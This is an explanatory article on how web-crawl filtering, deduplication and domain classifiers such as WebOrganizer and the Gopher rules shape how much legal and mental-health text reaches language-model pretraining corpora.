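# How domain classifiers and data filters shape what language models learn about law and mental health

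## From crawled web pages to a training mixture

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training. During pretraining, the model reads trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Developers take most of this text, called the pretraining corpus, from the web, but they discard far more of the web than they keep, and they use automated filters to make nearly all of those choices. The number of court judgments, contracts, clinical guidelines and support-forum posts that a model reads therefore depends heavily on filters that developers built for web text in general.

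*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) breaks every such filter into two parts. A scoring function gives each page a number, such as its length or its similarity to a Wikipedia article. A selection rule then turns that number into a decision, often by comparing it with a cut-off, or threshold. Filtering in the strict sense either keeps a page or drops it. Mixing, which comes last, can also repeat a page so that the model trains on it several times.

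### The steps in order

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Albalak and colleagues put it at around 250 billion pages and 11 petabytes, with 3 to 5 billion new pages each month. Large companies also run their own crawlers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) both describe crawlers that stop at paywalls and password prompts. Even before filtering, the training data therefore lacks subscription case-law databases, many journals and members-only support groups, unless the developer licenses them or finds copies elsewhere.

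Common Crawl stores each page as HTML code. An extraction program converts the code to plain text, ideally without the menus, adverts and footers. Programs differ in how much text they keep, and *FLUX* (2026), a paper on web-data pipelines, treats the choice as a trade-off between tokens kept, cleanliness and computation required. A language classifier then scores how likely the text is to be English. For *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) kept pages that scored 0.5 or more, which removed 61.7 percent of their data. The *Olmo 3* team (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI used a threshold of 0.65 for its open model.

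Rule-based cleaning removes or shortens pages without a trained model. The *Olmo 3* team blocked known spam and adult sites, then dropped pages that were very short, very long, full of symbols or highly repetitive. They ran these fast rules before the language classifier to save time. Soldaini and colleagues deleted every paragraph that did not end in a punctuation mark, which made up 22.7 percent of all characters.

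Deduplication is meant to keep one copy of each surviving page. The *Olmo 3* team first removed exact copies, which made up 67 percent of the pool. Next they looked for near-copies, such as pages that differ only in a header or footer, and kept the most recently crawled page from each group. Finally, they cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (about 80 words of English) from within pages, keeping at least one occurrence of each.

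A quality classifier scores web pages by how desirable they are as training text. NVIDIA's *Classifier-Based Filtering*, the documentation for a data-filtering toolkit, describes the usual method. The developer samples some text that counts as good, called the reference corpus, and some poorer text, trains a small classifier to tell them apart, runs it over every page and keeps the pages that score highly. The score therefore measures only how closely a page resembles the reference corpus. For *Olmo 3*, that corpus consisted of instructions with answers, chatbot conversations, and ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum. Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" because it suggests that the filter judges how informative a text is, when the criteria in use are "inherently ideological".

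Harm screening works in much the same way, but the classifiers score toxicity or sexual content instead of quality. Soldaini and colleagues trained one classifier for hate and another for "NSFW" material on a public set of labelled internet comments. They removed individual sentences that scored above a threshold and kept the rest of the page, so the remaining text can have gaps. Not every developer screens for harm separately. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a company's model report, scores safety together with factual accuracy, grammar, depth and several other qualities.

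A domain classifier assigns each page one category from a fixed list of topics or formats. (A domain here is a category of text, such as law or health, not a web address.) *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, used 18 subjects, including law. *Olmo 3* used 24 topics and built its classifier by distillation, which means training a small, fast model to copy the labels of a larger, slower one. It then split each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, which produced 480 bins of text.

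Mixing combines such bins into the final corpus. The developer can set each domain's share of the training tokens, called its mixture weight, and can add collections from outside the crawl. The training data for *K2-V2* (2025), another open model, includes 12 billion tokens from FreeLaw, a legal collection. In the final *Olmo 3* mixture, web pages supply 76.1 percent of the tokens and scientific PDFs 13.6 percent.

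The *Olmo 3* page counts show how quickly the pool shrinks. The percentages for pages follow from the team's counts.

| Step | Pages in | Pages out | Share of pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and language filter | 252.6 billion | 38.8 billion | 15% |
| Exact copies | 38.7 billion | 12.8 billion | 33% |
| Near-copies | 12.8 billion | 9.8 billion | 77% |
| Repeated passages | 9.8 billion | 9.7 billion | 99% (but 86% of the text) |
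| Quality selection and mixing | 9.7 billion | 3.15 billion | 33% |

About one crawled page in eighty reaches the model. Many of the discarded pages are duplicates, because Common Crawl revisits the same sites for years. The share of distinct writing lost must therefore be smaller than that ratio suggests.

Pipelines differ more in the order of their steps than in the steps themselves. *FLUX* calls the core design of Common Crawl pipelines "largely homogeneous", yet the pipeline for *CuraWeb* (2026), a web corpus, removed exact copies before applying its site blocklist. Removing the copies left 41.4 billion of 184.9 billion pages, or 22.4 percent. That figure is not comparable with the 33 percent in the table, because the *Olmo 3* team had already removed most of the junk before looking for copies.

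The order of the steps can also determine how much of a subject remains in the data. Reflection, the company behind *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), separated technical subjects from the rest of the web before rule-based cleaning, because the general rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in them. Exempting a subject in this way requires labelling it before cleaning. The *Olmo 3* team labelled topics only after cleaning and deduplication, so their labels cover only the documents that remained, and a statute removed by a punctuation or length rule was never counted as law. Many pipelines don't label topics at all. *CORTEX* (2026) compares four well-known web corpora (C4, DCLM, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC) and finds domain classification in none of them. A developer who filters for quality without looking at topics still ends up with some balance between law, health, sport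 and shopping. This balance, which results from the filter without anyone choosing it, is the implicit mixture.

### Thresholds and errors

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 mental-health pages, clinicians wrote 800 and members of a support forum wrote 200. Fifty of the forum posts encourage self-harm, and a developer wants to remove them. A classifier gives every page a score between 0 and 1, and the developer removes every page that scores above 0.5. Of the 100 pages removed, 40 encourage self-harm.

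Precision is the share of flagged pages that are actually harmful, here 40 out of 100, or 40 percent. Recall is the share of harmful pages that the classifier flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The retention rate is the share of text that remains after filtering, here 90 percent. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.8, the classifier might flag only 40 pages, 30 of them correctly. Precision would rise to 75 percent and recall would fall to 60 percent, so the filter would remove fewer harmless pages but leave in more harmful ones. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems without a better classifier.

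The overall retention rate can hide a good deal. Suppose that 90 of the 100 pages removed at the lower threshold were forum posts. Clinicians' pages then have a retention rate of almost 99 percent and forum posts one of 55 percent. Fifty of the 150 harmless posts have gone, and the headline figure is still 90. (For a quality classifier the direction flips, and pages below the threshold are the ones to go, but the arithmetic is the same.)

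Developers often test such choices with an ablation, an experiment that trains otherwise identical models with and without one ingredient. Soldaini and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters, small by current standards, on up to 150 billion tokens and compared their scores on eight datasets covering skills such as question answering and commonsense reasoning. A filter that improves scores on tests like these can still weaken a model's knowledge of subjects the tests barely cover. The *Olmo 3* team chose benchmarks for a much larger suite and gave priority to science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code. These priorities do not include law or explicitly mention mental health, though broad exam-style tests in the suite do include some law.

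### The kinds of legal and mental-health text

Legal text includes statutes, judgments, contracts, terms of service, law firms' web pages and questions from people who want to know their rights. These texts have little in common besides their subject. A filter that removes paragraphs without final punctuation will probably cut some of a statute's headings, numbered clauses and cross-references. Statutes also exist in many near-identical versions, because an amendment may change only a few words. Deduplication that keeps the most recently crawled copy may therefore discard the version currently in force.

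Judgments are long and may exceed length limits, and criminal judgments may trigger harm filters because they describe assaults and abuse in detail. For contracts and terms of service, the likely problem is repetition. Lawyers reuse standard clauses, and a clause on liability or arbitration easily exceeds 500 bytes, so a search for repeated passages like the one used for *Olmo 3* could strip many contracts of their most typical wording, though one copy of each clause would remain somewhere in the data. It is unclear whether this harms a model, which may need only a few copies to learn a standard clause.

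Law-firm pages and lay questions are closer to ordinary web prose than statutes are. A post that begins "my landlord has kept my deposit" may be too short to pass a length rule. If it passes and has a helpful answer beneath it, it looks rather like the explanations in ELI5, and a classifier that uses ELI5 as its reference corpus might well rank it above the statute that settles the matter. These are inferences from how the filters work, and only counts on real corpora can confirm them.

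Mental-health text varies partly with who writes it. Professionals write clinical guidelines and research papers in formal prose that quality filters are unlikely to reject, but institutions often publish them as PDFs, which a pipeline for web pages does not handle. The *Olmo 3* team ran a separate process for PDFs from academic sites. They collected 238 million documents, extracted usable English text from 160 million, had 156 million left after deduplication, and then removed documents containing sensitive personal information. Therapists' pages mix explanation with advertising and often follow a template. Self-help articles are probably the easiest case for a filter because they are tidy, general and written for strangers.

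Filters seem most likely to go wrong on first-person accounts and peer-support forums. People who write about a suicide attempt, an eating disorder or an abusive parent use the same words as people who encourage or threaten such things, and a classifier trained on rude comments may not separate the two. Sentence-level removal could delete the sentence about a suicide attempt and keep the paragraph about recovery. Forum posts also tend to be short, informal and full of quoted replies, so they can also be caught by length and repetition rules. Some forum posts enter the mixture separately from the crawl. Soldaini and colleagues added 89 billion tokens of Reddit posts this way, more than the roughly 74 billion they took from scientific papers and Wikipedia combined.

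One kind of text cannot easily replace another. A treatment guideline lists the symptoms of depression, while a forum post shows how a depressed person describes a bad week at work. A corpus could lose nearly everything patients wrote even if its total share of health text stayed the same.

### What developers disclose

Open projects publish their filters in detail, and often the data too. The *Olmo 3* counts come from one such project. *K2-V2*, from another, gives the percentage of pages filtered out at each stage.

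Developers can release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while keeping the training corpus private, so how much they disclose about their data varies. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on more than 32 trillion tokens but describes its data preparation only briefly, noting that it "largely" follows the previous version's preprocessing. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company describes a "more systematic and standardized" pipeline in similarly general terms. Reflection gives more detail, with about a dozen pages on pretraining data in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

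The leading closed developers disclose much less. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean sorting by topic, quality or harm, or all of these. OpenAI lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering for GPT-6 Astra, in the same words it used for GPT-5.2. According to an OpenAI privacy document (2025), the company first excludes known sources such as spam sites and aggregators of personal data, then removes duplicates. A site that republishes court records might or might not count as such an aggregator.

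Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, also lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* adds that the company removes irrelevant or harmful content "on a case-by-case basis". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, for a newer model, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card.

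The three public summaries follow a common template under the European Union's AI Act. The template has questions about data sources, crawlers, copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, but none about quality filters. A developer could describe its quality filters in an optional box for other information on data processing. OpenAI and Anthropic marked that box as not applicable, and Google left it empty.

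OpenAI includes "legal and government resources" among its most relevant crawled sites, and Google names the legal sector. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists technical documentation, open-source software, reference works, document-sharing sites and mathematics. None of the three mentions health, but that is weak evidence about what their models were trained on, because academic and government sites hold a lot of health text. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl as a source, so their filters start from much the same raw pages as those of the open projects. But we don't have their thresholds, reference corpora or order of steps, so retention rates from open corpora apply to GPT-6 or Claude only by inference.

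## How domain classifiers label legal and psychological pages

To measure what share of legal text a filter removes, researchers must first decide which pages count as legal text. People can't sort billions of pages by hand, so developers use domain classifiers. Any count of "law" or "health" pages in a pretraining corpus therefore depends on the classifier's list of categories and how reliably it applies them. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such classifier, WebOrganizer, in enough detail to trace how a page gets its label.

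### Building WebOrganizer

WebOrganizer gives each page one of 24 topics, which describe its subject, and one of 24 formats, which describe the type of document, such as a news article or a personal blog. A research paper on depression and a patient's blog about depression have the same topic, Health, but different formats. A page's topic reveals little about its format. The normalized mutual information between the two is about 0.10, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Wettig and colleagues also grouped pages automatically into 24 clusters of similar text. The clusters matched the topics fairly well (0.46) but the formats poorly (0.13), so automatic grouping would probably have put the paper and the blog together.

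The researchers based their categories on existing classifications of the web, including the directory Curlie and Google's advertising categories. They drafted descriptions, had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct (a large open-weight model from Meta) classify sample pages, and revised the descriptions after reading its answers. They wanted a short list with a reasonable amount of text in every category, so they merged small subjects into larger ones, such as mathematics into Science & Technology. They also merged comment sections with discussion forums, because Llama often had trouble telling them apart. This method tends not to create categories for subjects that are rare on the web or hard for a language model to recognise.

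Wettig and colleagues then had Llama label training examples. For each page, they gave it the web address, up to 50,000 characters of text, the 24 descriptions and five worked examples of borderline pages. They told it to pick the most prominent topic if a page had several. They shuffled the descriptions each time, because a model may favour an option for its position in a list. Each description had a letter from A to X, and they recorded the probability that Llama assigned to every letter. A page about child custody might get 55 percent for Social Life and 40 percent for Crime & Law (invented figures).

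Running a model with 405 billion parameters over a whole corpus would cost too much, so Wettig and colleagues distilled it into two classifiers with 140 million parameters each, one for topics and one for formats. They trained each classifier first on 1 million pages labelled by a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then on 80,000 pages labelled by the 405-billion-parameter model. The first stage exposed the classifiers to a wide range of pages, and the better labels in the second corrected their mistakes. The classifiers learned to reproduce Llama's probabilities as well as its top choice, which preserves some of the large model's uncertainty.

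Finally, they ran both classifiers over a 200-billion-token corpus from Common Crawl, which they had cleaned with rules and deduplicated. They kept only the most likely label for each page, which discarded the classifiers' uncertainty. The custody page would count entirely as Social Life and not at all as law.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The topic classifier's labels matched the large Llama model's on 93.5 percent of held-out pages, and on 87.1 percent for its worst topic. The format classifier's labels matched on 91.8 percent on average and 80.5 percent for its worst format. Two-stage training helped the weak categories most. Without it, agreement on the worst format was 74.1 percent. Including the page's web address also helped, especially with formats, where leaving it out lowered agreement by about three points. A judgment on a court's site could therefore get a different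 label from the same judgment on a blog.

These figures measure agreement with Llama. Wettig and colleagues report no comparison with human labels and stress that their categories are not a definitive "ground truth". If Llama consistently mislabels tenancy disputes, a classifier that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

The figures also cover only pages where Llama gave its chosen label a probability of at least 75 percent, which was 86 percent of pages for topics and 79 percent for formats. Agreement on the rest is unknown. The topic classifier's overall score could be anywhere from about 80 percent, if it got all of the remaining 14 percent wrong, to about 94 percent, if it got them all right. Pages on the border between law and another subject are probably more common in that 14 percent than elsewhere, so the published average likely overstates how well the classifier labels them.

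When Wettig and colleagues reshuffled the categories and examples, Llama gave the same topic as before 98 percent of the time and the same format 97 percent of the time, even though these were the easy pages. No student model could be expected to do much better. Wettig and colleagues don't name the worst topic or give separate scores for Crime & Law and Health, so the accuracy on those two could be anywhere from 87 percent up.

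### Where the written rules put law and mental health

The descriptions that Llama received include notes on what belongs in each category and what belongs elsewhere. The table lists those most relevant to law and mental health. Topics and formats are separate breakdowns of the same corpus, and each share is for the whole category.

| Kind of text | Category under the rules | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
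| Law enforcement and most crime | Crime & Law (topic) | 3.1% |
| Financial crime, litigation, taxes, regulations, insurance | Finance & Business (topic) | 7.5% |
| Legislation, social issues, activism | Politics (topic) | 7.9% |
| Renting and real estate | Home & Hobbies (topic) | 5.9% |
| Medicine, mental health, wellness, nutrition | Health (topic) | 6.5% |
| Family, friends and relationships | Social Life (topic) | 4.8% |
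| Terms of service, privacy policies, licences | Legal Notices (format) | 0.6% |
| Transcripts of court hearings | Audio Transcript (format) | 2.5% |
| An individual's experiences and opinions | Personal Blog (format) | 22.9% |
| Comment threads and discussion forums | Comment Section (format) | 8.3% |
| Forums with an explicit question-and-answer layout | Q&A Forum (format) | 0.8% |

Mental health has no label of its own. It falls under Health, along with cancer treatment, diets and veterinary science, so nobody can use these labels to count mental health pages separately. Health insurance, which determines whether many people can see a therapist, falls under Finance & Business. None of the label descriptions mention psychology as an academic subject, so Llama might label a page about a memory experiment as either Science & Technology or Health.

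Law has its own label, Crime & Law, but the rules assign a good deal of legal text to other labels. One rule reads "Financial crime and litigation fall under 'Finance & Business'". If "financial" applies only to "crime", the rule moves every lawsuit out of Crime & Law, including divorce and personal injury suits. If it applies to both words, the rule moves only financial lawsuits. Wettig and colleagues don't specify which reading is correct, and the classifier learned whichever one Llama applied.

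Other categories could contain a large amount of legal text. Finance & Business, Politics and Home & Hobbies together hold 21.3 percent of the tokens, about seven times as much as Crime & Law. If a tenth of that text were legal (an invented figure), it would add 2.1 points to the 3.1 percent labeled Crime & Law. But Crime & Law presumably also includes plenty of murder reports and police news that aren't legal text, so its share of tokens is a poor estimate of how much law is in a corpus and could be too high or too low.

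The examples for the Legal Notices format are the standard texts found at the bottom of websites. No format exists for statutes, judgments or negotiated contracts. Pages that show only a summary in front of a paywall, as those in subscription law databases often do, count as Truncated.

### Four invented pages

The labels below are what the written rules imply for four made-up pages. They are not output from the classifier.

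A published county court judgment ordering a tenant to leave a flat after four months of unpaid rent could fit several topics. Crime & Law is the obvious one, but the case is litigation about money, so it could also go under Finance & Business, and Home & Hobbies lists renting by name. The format is just as hard to choose. The closest fit may be Knowledge Article, which requires a neutral style and a reputable source, although its stated model is Wikipedia. A classifier might also pick Legal Notices for lack of a better option.

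If a widower keeps a blog about the two years since his wife's death, the format is clearly Personal Blog, but the topic of each post depends on what he writes about most. A post about the children's first Christmas without their mother belongs in Social Life, and a post about panic attacks and antidepressants belongs in Health. Because the classifier labels each page separately, it could split his account of the loss between two topics.

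A mother asks on a forum whether her ex-husband can move abroad with their son. This is a legal question about family life, so Social Life and Crime & Law both fit, and the classifier has to choose the more prominent one. If most of the replies discuss how to talk to the ex-husband, it will probably choose Social Life. The site also affects how the page is labeled, because the rules give Quora as an example of Q&A Forum and Reddit as an example of Comment Section, even though Reddit has forums devoted to legal questions and answers.

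The topic of a health agency's guideline on treating depression is almost certainly Health, but its format could be Knowledge Article or Academic Writing, depending on how the agency presents it.

Of the four pages, only the guideline, which clinicians wrote for other clinicians, has a topic that a classifier would reliably label. A count of health or legal text might leave out the widower's blog and the mother's question.

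Wettig and colleagues suggest nesting finer categories inside the broad ones and giving a page several labels when it covers several subjects. Others have since built classifiers of both kinds.

### Other label sets

NVIDIA's domain classifier, distributed with its NeMo Curator toolkit, is the closest alternative to WebOrganizer's topic list. Its 26 categories include Health and Law & Government. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Doctolib, an online booking service for medical appointments, used the multilingual version to classify 360 million web pages and 27 million PDFs in search of French medical text.

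Law & Government made up 2.3 percent of the French web pages but 16.5 percent of the French PDFs. For Health, the figures were 5.2 and 7.8 percent. A pipeline that handles only web pages would miss the PDFs, where French legal and official text is more concentrated. English PDFs may well show the same pattern, since courts and ministries everywhere often publish in that format, but these counts don't cover them. The 2.3 percent also isn't comparable to WebOrganizer's 3.1 percent for Crime & Law, because the languages differ, one figure counts documents and the other tokens, and NVIDIA's category includes government.

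Some pages about law and mental health may fall under other categories on NVIDIA's list. Sensitive Subjects took 3.0 percent of the French web pages, more than Law & Government did. It could include pages about suicide or abuse that would otherwise go to Health, though Huang and colleagues don't break the category down. They ran the classifier on only the first 512 tokens of each document, perhaps a page of print, while WebOrganizer's classifier can take 8,192. A judgment usually opens with the name of the court, so 512 tokens may be enough to classify it, but a long forum page may open with site announcements, and the classifier may not reach the discussion.

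Estimates of how many pages NVIDIA's classifier wrongly tags as Health depend on how strictly health is defined. Huang and colleagues wanted to rewrite the tagged pages as dense medical text, so they first had a language model check that each page contained enough medical facts. It rejected about 27.5 percent of them. But when they sorted the tagged web pages by subdomain, only 3.4 percent fell into a leftover class for pages that were too brief, too vague or not clearly about health. The difference probably consists largely of shop pages and general wellness articles, which are about health in the everyday sense but contain little medicine. A support-forum post might also fail the first check, since it can describe a depressive episode at length without naming a drug or procedure.

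The company Essential AI built a much finer set of labels for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 23.6 billion pages. Every page has labels in 12 categories, including subject, document type, difficulty and quality. The subject labels are numeric codes like those in the Dewey Decimal System used in libraries. Each extra digit narrows the subject, so 5 is science, 51 mathematics and 512 algebra. The labelling model can give a page a second code, so the custody question could in principle count as both law and family life, which WebOrganizer does not allow.

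Essential AI measured the quality of the labels with Cohen's kappa, a score for how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two labellers agree on 90 percent of pages and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.8. Essential AI compared its small labelling model, distilled from a larger one, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random pages. Kappa was 0.88 for the first digit of the subject code, 0.81 for the second and 0.63 for the third. Two labellers counted as agreeing if they had any code in common, even if they disagreed on the page's main subject.

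The drop in reliability at the third digit matters for law. In Dewey's scheme, law is 34, criminal law is 345, and private law, which includes tenancy and family disputes, is 346. If Essential AI's codes follow Dewey, the classifier can identify law fairly reliably but is much less reliable at separating a burglary trial from an eviction. Mental health would be harder still. Dewey puts psychology at 15 and diseases, including mental disorders, at 616. Only digits after the decimal point separate depression from diabetes, and the codes in *Essential-Web v1.0* stop at three digits.

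Essential AI also ran a test that used human judgment, which the other classifiers lack. People chose websites that were almost entirely about mathematics, and the company checked how many pages on those sites carried the mathematics code. The code appeared on 97.6 percent of them, compared with 0.52 percent of all pages. The company ran the same kind of test for programming, but not for law or medicine. A similar test for law would be easy to run, because courts and legislatures have well-known sites.

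Huang and colleagues sorted the pages that NVIDIA's classifier had tagged as Health into 15 subdomains, such as clinical guidelines, drug trials and commercial pages. None is for mental health, though the description of "Patient education & lifestyle" mentions "mental well-being" alongside diet and fitness. There is also no class for patients' own stories. If the widower's post about antidepressants were tagged as Health, it might be sorted into clinical cases, whose description covers single-patient narratives, or into the leftover class.

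The method was much the same as that of Wettig and colleagues. A smaller model labelled 1 million pages, a larger one labelled 490,000, and a compact classifier was trained on the first set and then the second. Training on the 490,000 better labels alone gave almost the same result, so the first stage was nearly unnecessary. Wettig and colleagues had only 80,000 good labels, which may explain why labels from a smaller model helped them more.

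Huang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number (twice their product, divided by their sum). The average across 10,000 held-out pages was 0.75. Public health scored highest, at 0.85, and patient education scored 0.79. The classifier found none of the 22 pages in one small class. Among the other classes, the leftover class scored lowest, at 0.58, and clinical guidelines scored 0.61. Precision for guidelines was 0.70 and recall only 0.54, so the classifier missed almost half of them. The large model had labelled 379 of the 10,000 pages as guidelines, while the small classifier tagged only about 290, judging by its precision and recall.

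So the depression guideline, the easiest of the four invented pages for WebOrganizer, has little more than an even chance of getting the right label here. The classifier isn't necessarily worse than WebOrganizer's, because its classes are narrower and its test included the pages on which the large model was unsure. The comparison suggests that broad labels score high partly because they are broad. The 15-class labels are still accurate enough for choosing training data in bulk, as later experiments on medical models did, but a count of guidelines based on them could be far off.

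### Rare categories and false alarms

When a category is rare, a classifier can label nearly every page correctly and still be wrong about many of the pages it tags. In an invented corpus of 100,000 pages, 1,000 concern tenancy law. A classifier with 87 percent recall, close to WebOrganizer's score on its worst topic, finds 870 of them. It also mistakenly tags 495 of the other 99,000 pages, or 0.5 percent. About 64 percent of the 1,365 tagged pages are therefore correct.

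The general formula is

precision = (share × recall) / (share × recall + (1 − share) × false-alarm rate)

where "share" is the true share of pages in the category. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, a category that makes up 10 percent of the corpus would have a precision of 95 percent. One that makes up 0.1 percent, such as custody questions perhaps, would have a precision of about 15 percent. The classifier is equally good in each case, and only the number of ordinary pages available for mistakes has changed. Wettig and colleagues publish no false-alarm rates, so nobody can work out these figures for Crime & Law.

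Essential AI trained a simple word-based classifier to find mathematics, as a baseline. It caught 74.6 percent of the pages on hand-picked mathematics sites but tagged 3.8 percent of the whole sample. If mathematics makes up about 0.5 percent of the web, as the company's own labels suggest, only about one in ten tagged pages was mathematical. Lowering the threshold raised recall to 98.5 percent, but the classifier then tagged nearly half the web.

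Mistakes like these distort any retention rate calculated from the labels. Suppose a quality filter keeps 20 percent of true tenancy-law pages and 60 percent of pages mistakenly tagged as tenancy law, perhaps chatty articles about decorating a rented flat. Of the 1,365 tagged pages, it keeps 174 of the 870 real ones and 297 of the 495 mislabeled ones. The measured retention rate is therefore 34.5 percent, even though the filter removed 80 percent of the true tenancy-law pages.

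## Rule-based and Wikipedia-similarity filters

Several older filters ignore a page's topic. Some count surface features, such as the number of words or repeated phrases, and others score how closely a page resembles Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users have linked to. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tried ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites and found that such filters still remove some subjects much more often than others.

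### The Gopher rules

The best-known set of rules comes from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model. The filter removes any page that breaks even one rule.

| Measurement | The rule removes a page if |
|---|---|
| Length | it has fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words |
| Average word length | it is under 3 or over 10 characters |
| Hash signs, or ellipses | there is more than one for every ten words |
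| Lines that start with a bullet point | they exceed 90% of lines |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | they exceed 30% of lines |
| Words containing at least one letter | they fall below 80% of words |
| Common words | it has fewer than two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* |
| Duplicate lines or paragraphs | they exceed 30% of lines or paragraphs, or 20% of characters |
| Most frequent phrase of two, three or four words | it exceeds 20%, 18% or 16% of characters |
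| All repeated phrases of five to ten words | they exceed 15% of characters for five words, falling to 10% for ten |

The repetition limits are strict for legal drafting. Suppose ten clauses in a 1,000-word lease open with "The Tenant must not, without the prior written consent of the Landlord". Those 12 words make up about 12 percent of the text, which is over the limit for ten-word phrases, so the rule removes the whole lease.

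DeepMind preferred rules to a classifier trained on Wikipedia or Reddit links because such a classifier "could inadvertently erase certain dialects, sociolects and writing styles". To test the rules, the company trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 5-gigabyte samples of text. The rules clearly lowered the models' prediction error on three tests, none of which was about law or medicine. One of the tests used summaries, and another involved predicting words in books.

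More recent experiments suggest that the benefit of filtering depends on how much computation a developer uses. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The version filtered only by the repetition rules kept 45.3 percent of the tokens. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more, after enough passes over the data, predicted held-out text best when trained on the whole sample. At every level of computation, at least two other versions beat the repetition-only version. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter might start to give better results at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, so this is not yet a reason for developers to drop their filters.

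Most later datasets have kept DeepMind's Gopher rules. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) adopted them, and *DataComp-LM* (2024) took them from RefinedWeb for the DCLM corpus. According to *Mangosteen* (2025), a paper on a Thai corpus, Dolma uses all of them. *FineWeb2* (2025) has a separate list of common words for each language but still requires two per page, and *MoganBert-TR* (2026) lists "Gopher/C4-style" rules among the filters for a Turkish model. For *Olmo 3*, length rules alone removed about 40 percent of the pool. In an experiment for *FLUX*, a standard set of filters that includes the Gopher rules cut the remaining tokens by 44.8 percent, but the resulting model scored better on benchmarks.

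Some developers have loosened the limits. *Essential-Web v1.0* allows repeated ten-word phrases to take up half of a page's characters, so the lease would pass. The *CuraWeb* team at the Chinese company Meituan calculated that the original limits would keep 32.6 percent of its pages. It dropped five rules, including one that removed long documents, relaxed three more and kept 87.3 percent. The loosened rules hardly changed the balance of topics, with large categories such as shopping shrinking by 0.2 to 0.7 percent. The team doesn't give a topic breakdown for the original limits, which would have removed far more pages. Both pipelines exempt mathematics and code from some or all of the rules, because the rules wrongly flag formulas and symbols as junk, but neither exempts law or health.

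### Perplexity under a model of Wikipedia

Perplexity filters replace the list of rules with a single score. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, a paper from Facebook's AI laboratory, trained a small language model on Wikipedia and used it to score pages from Common Crawl. The model gives each token a probability based on the four tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

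perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity is 200. A sentence like "The court dismissed the appeal" should score fairly low, because encyclopedia articles contain many similar phrases. "He aint gave back my deposit" should score much higher, though both sentences are clear to a reader.

Wenzek and colleagues set cutoffs by sorting the pages in each language by perplexity and dividing them into equal thirds, called head, middle and tail. They trained simple word representations on each third and tested them on analogy puzzles. In English, the representations trained on the head scored 77.9 percent, and those trained on the tail scored 62.0 percent.

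The tail also contained good text. Wenzek and colleagues mention blog comments written the way people speak and "very specialized forums with specific jargon". A forum for people who take lithium for bipolar disorder would probably contain both conversational writing and jargon, and a forum for tenants in dispute with a housing association might too. The researchers give no figures for either kind of text. They thought some of the tail might be useful and chose not to delete anything based on the score, but later projects used the same method to discard pages.

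DeepMind considered ranking pages by likelihood for Gopher but decided against it. It objected to the cost and the risk of bias, and to the possibility that a model would assign high likelihood to repetitive text of poor quality.

### GPT-3's classifier and its random cut

OpenAI used a quality classifier instead in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The classifier was trained to distinguish a reference corpus of Wikipedia, books and WebText (pages linked from Reddit posts that other users had voted up) from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, with 1 the closest match to the reference corpus.

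OpenAI then made the cut partly random, so that some unusual pages would survive. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. A setting called alpha controls how strict the filter is. With the software function that OpenAI used, the chance of keeping a page works out as

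chance of keeping = 1 / (2 − score)^alpha

OpenAI set alpha to 9. The filter always keeps a page that scores 1, but it keeps a page that scores 0.9 only 42 percent of the time. The rate falls to 2.6 percent at a score of 0.5 and to about 1 in 500 at 0. If a court judgment scored 0.5 because it resembled neither an encyclopedia article nor a page linked in a popular Reddit post, the filter would discard it about 97 percent of the time.

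*The Pile* (2021), an early open corpus, copied the method with only Reddit-linked pages as its reference corpus. It set alpha to 3, which kept 23.9 percent of pages, because that produced the amount of text needed. An alpha of 9 would have kept 6.0 percent. Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) varied alpha from 1 to 8 while holding the training set at 40 gigabytes, and found that filtering too hard made models worse at the tasks they were later tested on.

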